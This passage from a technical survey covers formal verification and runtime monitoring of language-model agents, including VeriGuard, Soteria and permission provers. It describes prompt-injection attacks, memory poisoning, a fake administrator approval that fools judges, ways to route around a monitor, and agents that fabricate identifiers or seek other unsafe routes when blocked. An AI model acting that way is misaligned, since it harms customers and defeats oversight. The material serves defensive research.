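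Larger and newer models would probably do much better, and the algorithm would work for them too, because it uses only their answers. But generating those answers can take a long time. DeepSeek's model, which generates a chain of reasoning before each answer, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while none of the other models took longer than 14 seconds.

### A known environment and no memory

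The engineer has to supply the whole MDP, including its probabilities. If the real ice is more slippery than the modelled ice, the figure of 0.18 no longer applies. AJPF needed no probabilities for the care robot because it allowed any perception to arrive at any time, but for the same reason it could not have computed one. The set of states must also be finite and small enough to enumerate. That rules out an agent that reads its email, since nobody can list every message it might receive.

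The agent must also have no memory. The algorithm queries the model once per state and assumes the same answer on every later visit. This assumption is reasonable only if the prompt describes nothing except the current state. Many language-model agents include earlier steps in the prompt, so the model might choose left on the first visit to a cell and right on the second.

A checker can handle a limited memory by treating each possible history as a state of its own. With 16 states and histories of ten states, this gives

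16¹⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

histories, or about 1.1 trillion. At one query per second, which is roughly what Llama needed, the check would take about 35,000 years. Most of these histories can never occur, because the agent cannot jump across the grid. At most four cells can follow any given cell, so no more than 16 × 4⁹, or about 4.2 million, histories are possible. Querying the model for all of them would still take seven weeks, on a grid that a person could draw in a minute. Each additional remembered step could multiply the time by up to four.

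### Whether the same prompt gets the same answer

The remaining assumption is that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose instead that it has the same small probability of answering "RIGHT" each time the agent on the top row visits cell 1. That move has a one-in-three chance of ending in the hole in cell 5. Because the agent keeps returning to cell 1, the probability that it eventually falls in is 1 instead of 0, though this may take many thousands of moves.

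In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker report an equally large difference for an agent trained to climb a wall while objects fall from above. The probability of a collision was 0 when they considered only the agent's most likely action in each state, and 1 when they included every action the agent might take, weighted by its probability.

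Gross and colleagues try to make the answers repeatable by fixing the random seed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A fixed seed makes these draws the same each time, while setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software pick the most likely token instead of drawing. But *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that neither setting prevents the probabilities themselves from changing.

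A language model's responses to the same prompt can change, even at temperature zero, because servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a different total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines whose results do not depend on the batch, all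 1,000 responses were the same.

A rounding error changes the answer only if two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary negligibly between runs when they are near 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. A one-word answer is therefore fairly stable in states where the model gives one action almost all the probability. A model that reasons at length before it answers has many more opportunities for a near tie, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

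Some serving programs now have deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the one in SGLang. According to Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, take 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the output of a whole batch by 56%. Xin and colleagues get repeatable results at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency by fixing only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch.

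The existing deterministic modes do not always work either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model assigns to tokens, bit by bit, while varying the batch and the way the server splits up and reuses its work. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, also in the table above, all four had mismatches. Many of these differences would be too small to change a word, but a proof that relies on identical answers cannot assume that all of them are. Qin and colleagues therefore built a serving program with a machine-checked proof that the same prompt and sampler settings always give the same output, whatever else the server is doing. The proof holds for one fixed combination of model, hardware and software, and it assumes that the compiler and the graphics processor work correctly.

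Gross and colleagues ran the models on their own machine, where other users' requests couldn't be batched with theirs, so their assumption was probably sound. It would be much riskier for a model hosted by a company. OpenAI promises only its "best effort" to honour a seed and may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Microsoft warns that responses to identical requests commonly vary, even with the same seed and the same reported server configuration. According to the model marketplace OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so engineers can't set it to zero.

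Providers also alter models that are already in use. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 state that text from Opus 4.7 and two other models carries a watermark. If this watermark works by influencing the choice of words, as many do, a policy checked before the change might give different answers afterwards, even if nothing in the agent's own files had changed.

### Including every likely answer

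The checker could take the model's varying answers into account instead of forcing it to give the same answer each time. For trained agents, Gross and Spieker do this by multiplying the probability of each action by the probabilities of its consequences. Doing the same for a language model requires its token probabilities, which Ollama, the software that ran the models in the Frozen Lake study, did not provide.

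An earlier tool, LLMchecker, does use token probabilities, but it checks text rather than actions. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes how it builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has k tokens, and it stops after L steps. It assigns the remaining probability to a state that it does not explore further.

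Even short texts lead to large trees. For the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5, the tree for Mistral 7B had 255,085 states. The tool took more than six hours to build it and about seven more to check it. It computed a probability of 3.65% that the next five tokens lean towards male terms. This is a lower bound, because the continuations in the tree may cover as little as 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the total probability, and even less where the limit of 15 tokens applies. An answer like "UP" takes only a token or two, so a similar analysis of a decision policy might take little computation, but it would be infeasible for a model that writes pages of reasoning first.

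### A lookup table in place of the model

When the state-by-state check finishes, the checker has a lookup table with the model's answer for every state the agent can reach. Mistral's table for Frozen Lake has four rows, all with the answer "UP".

The engineer could install this table in the agent in place of the language model. The agent would then behave exactly as it did in the check, so the result would apply in full. Batches, seeds and provider updates would no longer affect its choices, and each decision would take a fraction of a millisecond. Reaching a state missing from the table would show that the model of the environment was wrong, and the agent could stop, whereas a language model would produce an unchecked answer.

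A table with 4.2 million histories and one byte for each action would take up about four megabytes, far less than the language model itself. A table with a trillion entries would be inconvenient to store, but nobody could have completed the check that produces it. So whenever this kind of check succeeds, the deployed agent can use the table instead of running the model. The model has in effect written a program at design time, much as in compiled AI, and the guarantee applies to that program.

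This argument applies only to checks that go through the states one by one. Other methods analyse the neural network itself and can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no table could list. But Gross and Spieker say these methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons, and language models are among the largest networks.

A language model is not needed to solve such a task, because the method requires a complete MDP and standard algorithms can compute an optimal policy directly from that. The calculation that gave 14/17 for Frozen Lake is an example. Gross and colleagues aim to compare language models exactly rather than by sampling runs, and a small artificial task with a known best result is useful for that.

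### A bound for every possible policy

If the environment is known, an engineer can also bound the probability of failure without querying the language model. A model checker can consider every available action in every state and compute the highest probability of failure that any policy could cause. In a finite MDP, a policy cannot exceed this maximum probability of reaching a bad state by using memory or randomness. The bound therefore covers every language model, with any prompt, seed or amount of history, as long as the assumption about the environment holds.

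The bound over all policies is also quick to compute. In one of Gross and Spieker's tests, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles. Checking its trained policy took 22 minutes and gave a probability of 0.84 for a collision within 100 steps. Computing the bound took two seconds, but the result was 1.0, which no probability can exceed.

The bound for Frozen Lake is just as uninformative, because an agent that keeps heading for the nearest hole will certainly fall in. Most environments allow an agent to fail deliberately, and the bound has to cover the worst policy. The bound is useful only where every available action is acceptable, as it was for the care robot with the repaired tea rule. In Frozen Lake, the engineer would have to make the dangerous moves unavailable, for example with a program that blocks them before the agent carries them out.

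## A running model whose actions are checked against verified rules

In Frozen Lake, a small program could block every move that might slide the agent into a hole. The risk of falling in would then be 0 whichever language model chose the moves, and nobody would have to query the model in advance. But the best possible chance of reaching the frisbee would drop from 14/17 (82%) to 5/8 (about 63%), because an agent that slid into cell 6 would stay there forever. Cell 6 lies between two holes, so every move from it risks a fall and the program would block them all.

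Such a program is a monitor, which examines each proposed action before the agent carries it out and can block it. On the ice it needs only a map. For an agent that sends email or moves money, somebody has to write the rules. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write them as code before deployment. Tools test and verify this code, which then checks the actions of a running agent. VeriGuard therefore combines design-time use, for the rules, with runtime use, for the agent. (Soteria, a system that verifies a new plan for each task, has a monitor too.)

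### From a request in English to verified code

The process begins with a request in English and a description of the agent. One sample request in the paper is that the agent cannot send emails to addresses outside the company. Suppose the company's domain is example.com. A language model writes a Python function that allows or refuses each email, and lists the facts the function needs. A separate prompt produces the constraints that the function has to satisfy. The first draft of the function might be:

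```
def policy(arguments):
    for domain in arguments["recipient_domains"]:
        if domain == "example.com":
            return True, "company address"
    return False, "outside address"
```

In the first stage, clarification, the model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, for instance whether a subsidiary's domain counts and whether the rule covers people who only receive a copy. Suppose the user answers that only example.com counts and that the rule covers every recipient. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible answers and records them as assumptions.

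Next, the model writes test cases and the system runs them. Suppose one test is an email to a colleague and another is an email to a stranger. The function allows the first and refuses the second, so it passes both tests. If a test failed, the model would receive the error message and try again, up to a fixed number of times.

The last stage is formal verification with Nagini, a verifier for Python programs. It tries to prove a statement of the form

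{C_pre} p {C_post},

where p is the function. If the preconditions C_pre hold when the function starts, it finishes and the postconditions C_post hold afterwards. Here the postcondition is that the function returns True exactly when every domain on the list is example.com.

The proof fails because, if an email goes to a colleague and a stranger, the function finds the colleague's domain first and returns True without checking the stranger's. The verifier's error goes back to the model, which rewrites the function to refuse the email at the first outside domain and allow it only after checking the whole list. The proof then succeeds for lists of any length.

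### What happens to a forbidden email

Suppose the deployed agent has to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to a colleague. The page contains a hidden instruction to copy the email to an address at outside.net, and the agent proposes an email to both addresses. VeriGuard intercepts the proposed email. A language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the list of domains, example.com and outside.net, for which the verified function returns False.

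Miculicich and colleagues tried four responses to a violation and a combination of two of them. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which attackers try to manipulate agents. The figures are averages over four kinds of attack.

| Response | Effect | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task termination | Ends the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Action blocking | Blocks the action, and the agent continues with later ones | 0% | 38.1% |
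| Tool execution halt | Stops only the offending tool call and returns no result | 0% | 44.6% |
| Collaborative re-planning | Tells the agent which rule it broke and asks for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Re-planning with tool halt | Stops the call and explains why | 0% | 63.3% |

With re-planning alone, the agent gets a warning but can still send the email. With the combination, the email to outside.net is blocked, and the agent learns why and can write just to the colleague.

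### What the proof covers

The theorem guarantees that the function's answer satisfies the constraints for every list of domains. The agent may still fail to complete its task, since an agent that never sent an email would never break the rule.

The theorem also does not cover the list itself, which a language model fills in while the agent is running. If the model misses the recipients and returns an empty list, the verified function allows the email, because an empty list contains no outside domain. The paper's sample prompt for this step contains a small example of the risk, giving a recipient's address as dng@example.com in the sample reasoning but dona@example.com in the sample output. The function would check the address in the output, but the email might go to the other one.

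For email, ordinary code could read the recipients from the proposed tool call. Miculicich and colleagues use a model instead because an agent's data may be unstructured and fixed parsing code would make the system less flexible. They acknowledge that a model generates the constraints, so the user has to check by hand that the constraints match the request.

### Zero successful attacks, with or without a proof

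Agent Security Bench has ten agents in settings such as finance and commerce. Its attacks put instructions into the user's request or a tool's output, plant false entries in the agent's memory, or hide a trigger in its planning instructions. The most informative baseline is a guardrail that receives the same information as VeriGuard but has a language model judge each action without any code.

The table below shows averages recalculated from the paper's results for the four attacks, because three of the paper's own averages do not match those results. All columns except the first show the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

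| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | No defence | Guardrail | VeriGuard | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 46.2% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.4% | 85.1% | 99.8% |

VeriGuard and the guardrail both reduced successful attacks to 0 with every model, but agents completed 8 to 17 percentage points more tasks with VeriGuard. Verification may have little to do with this gain. When VeriGuard simply blocked actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 38.1% of its tasks, fewer than with the guardrail. This suggests that much of the gain comes from explaining the violation and letting the agent plan again. With Claude, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks with VeriGuard than with no defence.

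Miculicich and colleagues added the stages one at a time, and successful attacks had already fallen to 0 before they added formal verification. The benchmark results are therefore no evidence that the proof stopped any attack. A proof is useful for cases that nobody thought to test, such as the email sent to both a colleague and a stranger, and a benchmark may contain few of those.

Two other tests concerned access rules. In one, VeriGuard made no mistakes on questions about hospital databases that some users are not allowed to see. In the other, which used web tasks with restrictions for certain users, the version with GPT-4o caught 99% of violations, but about 9% of its refusals were wrong. It was 95.1% accurate, more than hard-coded rules (77.5%) but less than AGrail (98.4%), a guardrail that uses a model to judge compliance.

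### Forbidding a payment and requiring a receipt

No amount of verification would let a monitor enforce every rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, state the difference between safety and liveness exactly. They treat a property as a set P of infinite runs. For a run σ, let σᵢ be its first i states. P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P,

so every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation β can put right. P is a liveness property if

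∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P,

so every finite beginning α still has some continuation that satisfies P.

Every property is provably the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose an agent may pay only approved suppliers and must eventually send a receipt for each payment. The restriction to approved suppliers is the safety part, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking any other payment. The requirement to eventually send receipts is the liveness part, and the monitor never observes a violation of it because the agent could still send them later.

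Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), shows that this limit applies to every monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops it before a violation. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far. It must stop a run as soon as the run becomes unacceptable, even if a later step would have made up for it, because the program might halt before that step. Every rejection also happens after finitely many steps. Any rule the monitor can enforce is therefore a safety property.

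In one of Schneider's examples, a seller may do nothing after a customer pays except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor could block every other action an agent tries after a payment until the agent sends the receipt, but it could not make the agent send it.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule such as "Send the receipt within ten minutes", because it cannot stop the clock. The rule is still a safety property, since any violation is clear once ten minutes have passed. A monitor can enforce a deadline of ten steps by halting the agent before the tenth step if the receipt is unsent and that step would not send it.

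Another option is to hold the payment until the receipt is ready. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares this with a monitor that must decide on each irreversible action before it happens. If the monitor allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. A program that can delay actions avoids both problems, but an agent often needs the result of a payment before it can write an accurate receipt. It is simpler to have ordinary code send a receipt after every payment, so that the receipt doesn't depend on the language model.

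Secrecy is difficult for another reason. Whether an email reveals something from a confidential file depends on whether the agent would have written the same email if the file had been different, but a monitor can check only the actual run. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as not letting the agent send anything after it reads the file, but this also blocks harmless emails.

### What a monitor has to see and control

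Even for a safety property, Schneider's result assumes that every relevant step passes through the monitor, that the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor can stop the program. The first assumption is easy to violate because there may be many ways to do the same thing. If the monitor checks only the email tool, an agent that can run commands might send the same text with a command, or put it in a calendar invitation to someone outside the company.

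Stopping is usually harmless for software, but not always for machines. An unmanned aircraft that meets another aircraft head-on, for example, cannot halt. If a monitor refused every manoeuvre, the aircraft would keep flying towards the collision, so the monitor needs a safe fallback action as well as a list of forbidden ones.

The monitor also needs the facts that its rules mention. In Ray's example, an assistant must not exceed a daily limit on payments to any one recipient. If the limit is $100, two payments of $60 are each under the limit but together exceed it, so the monitor needs a running total and a reliable clock, both of which ordinary code can provide. Another of Ray's rules forbids sending personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Code can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, and a language model making that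 decision will sometimes be wrong.

Ray had 23 such judges score 132 instructions, some harmless and some from attacks, and aimed to set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most 5% of violations. With the small amount of calibration data available, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

Attackers can also influence what a judge reads. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Persuasive text can't change how VeriGuard's code evaluates its arguments, but the model that fills in those arguments may read text written by an attacker. Ray did not test that kind of model.

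### The cost of blocking

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. They explain that agents looked for other unsafe routes when the monitor blocked them. They conclude that enforcement makes agents less likely to complete tasks safely, but rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

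In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. In the version with the most checks, a second copy of the same model compared each proposed action with the company's rules and could reject it. After three rejections in a row, the system let the action through, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked episodes.

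| Setting | Completed, no checks | Completed, with checks | Completed safely, no checks | Completed safely, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as low without any checks, so blocking did not cause the low rates. The checks slightly increased safe success in three of the four settings, and overall success fell noticeably only for GLM-4-9B in the airline tasks. The checked agents, which also had a separate planning step, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unchecked agents.

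The 94% figure comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. It is hard to reconcile with this model making up identifiers in 93.7% of its shop episodes. The checking model probably missed many of these, since Sah and colleagues report that a text-only verifier has difficulty identifying where an identifier came from. In one case, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so an agent running without checks looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the agent got into an account without verifying the customer.

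Sah and colleagues suggest having ordinary code reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. A monitor could enforce this rule because it is a safety property about facts a program can record exactly. The rule would need an exception for identifiers the customer supplied, because otherwise customers could not log in.

Ray provides better evidence that blocking reduces task success, having run a small agent on 949 episodes with and without a monitor. A strict monitor blocked 78% of the agent's calls, which reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% but also reduced completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 3.2% of attacks succeeded.

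Blocking an action can also create new problems, because the agent reacts to the block. In a paired test of 389 episodes, the strict monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was running. An engineer therefore cannot predict a monitor's effect by applying it to recordings of an unmonitored agent. Two agents with identical recordings might react differently to a block, with one stopping safely and the other proposing a different violation.

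### Proofs about an agent's permissions

VeriGuard's proof checks code against a contract. Engineers can also analyse the rules themselves before an agent runs, to see whether they permit something nobody intended. NVIDIA does this in OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments called sandboxes. A supervisor checks each sandbox's outgoing requests and can, for example, let an agent read through a service but not write through it. It also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot take them and use them elsewhere.

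A separate tool, the policy prover, examines the permissions without running the agent. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies it to permission changes in long-running agents, which people struggle to review at the rate agents need them. The basic question is containment, or whether everything the new rules allow lies within a boundary set by the operator. In logic, this amounts to searching for a request r such that

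allowed(r) ∧ ¬boundary(r).

Suppose the boundary lets an agent read all the company's code repositories but write only to one called `docs`, and an engineer proposes a rule that allows any request to any repository. A solver such as Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, would find a request that the rule allows but the boundary forbids, perhaps one to delete the payroll repository. If the engineer limits the rule to reading, the solver can prove that no such request exists, and the proof holds whichever language model runs the agent.

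The first version of the prover, which the developer zredlined (2026) submitted in April, checked whether a set of permissions lets data leave the sandbox and whether it lets the agent write when the operator intended read-only access. Both checks concern the routes Schneider warned about, where one permission undoes the effect of another.

Whether a tool can always answer such questions depends on the language of the rules. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of rules would ever block anything. An algorithm can decide this for a more restricted language that still covers spending limits and withdrawn access. Raman (2026) writes in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparisons between Cedar policies are decidable.

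A containment proof covers only the permissions included in the model. An agent with permission to write to `docs` can still fill it with nonsense. Rules applied to each request separately also cannot express "send nothing after reading the payroll file", because that depends on what the agent has done before. Raman describes Cedar as a path towards rules of this kind, which would require the supervisor to keep a record of earlier requests.

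## Plans generated and verified anew for each task

A monitor examines one proposed action at a time. It can stop an airline's agent from cancelling a ticket the customer has already used, but it can't provide an alternative plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a whole plan for each task. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks the plan against the company's rules before the agent calls any tools. A monitor then checks the agent's actions as it works.

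Generating a new plan for each task uses the language model at runtime, but a verifier can prove properties of that specific plan before the agent's first action. The proof's value depends on whether the agent then follows the plan.

### Proposing plans and testing them

Pairing a model that proposes plans with a program that tests them is an older idea. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Its results on graph-colouring problems got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct answers and ended up with wrong ones.

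LLM-Modulo is a loop in which external programs called critics test each plan the model generates. If a critic rejects the plan, its feedback goes into the next prompt. With the plan validator VAL as the critic, the model solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds. On a version of the problems with disguised names, it solved only about 10%.

Every plan the system returns has passed VAL, so when it solved only 10% of the disguised problems, it returned no plan for the rest instead of a wrong one. The system's soundness comes from the critics and doesn't depend on the model, which determines how often the system finds a plan.

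Some language models can now plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several models on 360 newly generated planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best of three classical planners solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The researchers still checked every plan with the validator VAL and discarded the invalid ones, because a model that usually plans well can still produce an invalid plan.

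Other systems check a new plan for each task. In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a model checker tests everyday plans against rules the user has confirmed. In one example, a counsellor must escort family members to a room one at a time without leaving two who quarrel alone together. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses the model checker Spin to check a farm robot's mission before the robot sets out, though a language model also writes the specification.

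Kambhampati has since helped move the checks into the model's reasoning. The system *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) tests intermediate steps while the model is still working and interrupts it if a step breaks a rule. Only actions that change something have to wait for the check. On a set of telecom support tasks, the system raised a fairly small model's completion rate from 32% to 87%.

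### A cancellation plan that fails

Soteria's plans can branch, so one plan can cover several possible answers from a tool. Each plan is a guarded transition system. Its states are the stages of a procedure, and each transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call. A transition may have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the agent can take the transition.

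In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. Among other things, the airline requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights, and it allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
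4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

The plan never checks for flown flights. The rule that it breaks looks like this in logic:

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃d ∈ NoFlown: d ≺ c ∧ d.id = c.id ∧ d.result = true

Every cancellation must come after a call to the tool that checks for flown flights. Both calls must concern the same reservation, and the tool must have returned "true", meaning that the customer hasn't flown.

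To check this, Soteria translates the plan into Dafny and adds a log, used only for the proof, that records the calls along each path in order. Dafny then tries to prove the rule at every point where the plan can end. On the path through step 4, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. Soteria reports the failed rule to the model, which repairs the plan.

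The repaired plan has to add the missing tool call after looking up the reservation and continue towards the cancellation only if the answer is "true". A plan that called the tool but ignored its answer would fail again, because the rule requires the answer to be "true".

### Contracts, progress and policy

The rule about flown flights is a policy specification, which concerns the order of calls and the data that passes between them. Soteria also checks two other things.

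Each tool has a contract made up of a precondition and a postcondition, like the functions in VeriGuard. A payment tool may require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. At each state s, the verifier works out a formula Σ(s) that describes everything the earlier guards and postconditions imply about the plan's variables. If a transition with guard g calls a tool with precondition P, Dafny has to prove

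Σ(s) ∧ g → P.

The progress check looks for two kinds of mistake. Σ(s) must be satisfiable, since otherwise the plan contains a branch that can never run. At least one of the guards must also be true in every situation that Σ(s) allows:

Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

In the example, the guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours, and Dafny would reject it.

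A useless plan, such as one that looks up the reservation and then always refuses to cancel it, can still pass all three checks unless its own contract rules that out. Soteria also rejects plans with loops, because it can translate a plan into Dafny only if every path ends. The planning programs that GPT-5.6 Sol proved correct in Lean had no such limit, but those proofs took too long to produce while a customer waits on the line.

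### Reusing verified procedures

Plans for long requests are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of pre-verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. If a customer wants to cancel and get a refund, the model only has to combine two sub-plans. Dafny treats each sub-plan as a single tool call with a contract and doesn't recheck its internal steps.

He and colleagues tested the benefit of sub-plans on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, which could revise each plan up to eight times. Dafny fully verified 38 of 60 plans without sub-plans and 65 of 68 with them. About half of the plans with sub-plans passed on the first attempt. The remaining failures were also easier to fix, because most were syntax errors rather than broken rules.

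If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the one that passed the most, whereas LLM-Modulo would stop. Soteria also warns the agent about the rules that Dafny couldn't prove.

### A plan the agent may ignore

The agent that carries out the plan is again a language model. It receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. For example, once a result shows that a booking is 26 hours old, the branch for newer bookings disappears. The agent can still call any tool at any time.

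The monitor keeps a record of the agent's calls. Before each new call, it checks the tool's precondition and tests whether adding the call to the record would break a rule. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step, and the flowchart shows the agent how to recover. These checks need no theorem prover because the monitor only evaluates the formulas on one concrete list of calls.

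### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 shop tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs involving files, documents and other software. They compared it with four baselines: an agent without a guardrail; NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call; and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts.

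A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking any formal rules. For each model, the table gives the highest completion rate and the highest success rate among the baselines. Soteria broke no rules, so its two rates are the same. Costs are averages per task.

| Tasks and model | Completed, best baseline | Success, best baseline | Success, Soteria | Cost, no guardrail | Cost, Soteria |
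|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 38.6% | 45.6% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
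| Shop, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | $0.07 | $0.20 |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% | $0.34 | $0.08 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

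Soteria had the highest success rate in every row, but some of its lead comes from the definition of success. On Toolathlon, it never completed more tasks than the best baseline. With Opus, it completed 8 of the 43 tasks. The agent without a guardrail completed 13 but broke a rule in 8 of them.

The gains for Opus in the shop are more convincing because the agent actually completed many more tasks there. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. In one case it made 11 calls to prepare an exchange and never carried it out. A plan that lists the final step helps with this kind of failure, but it might help just as much without a proof.

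The main results come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three revisions per plan to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlap. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, and Soteria had none.

Soteria cost more than the unguarded agent in conversations, where it writes a new plan at every turn. It cost less on Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan and the agent wasted fewer steps. On the airline tasks, planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and less than eight seconds in 99% of turns. He and colleagues don't give a separate time for Dafny. AJPF's checks took far longer, but they covered whole agents, whereas Dafny checks only one short plan without loops.

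### What removed the violations

To find out what each part of Soteria does, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The percentages are success rates.

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
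| With verification and sub-plans | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Verification alone prevented three violations with each model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The monitor prevented all the rest and also accounts for most of the rise in success. With Gemini, the agent completed 31 of the 50 tasks both with and without the monitor, but 12 of the 31 completed without it included a violation.

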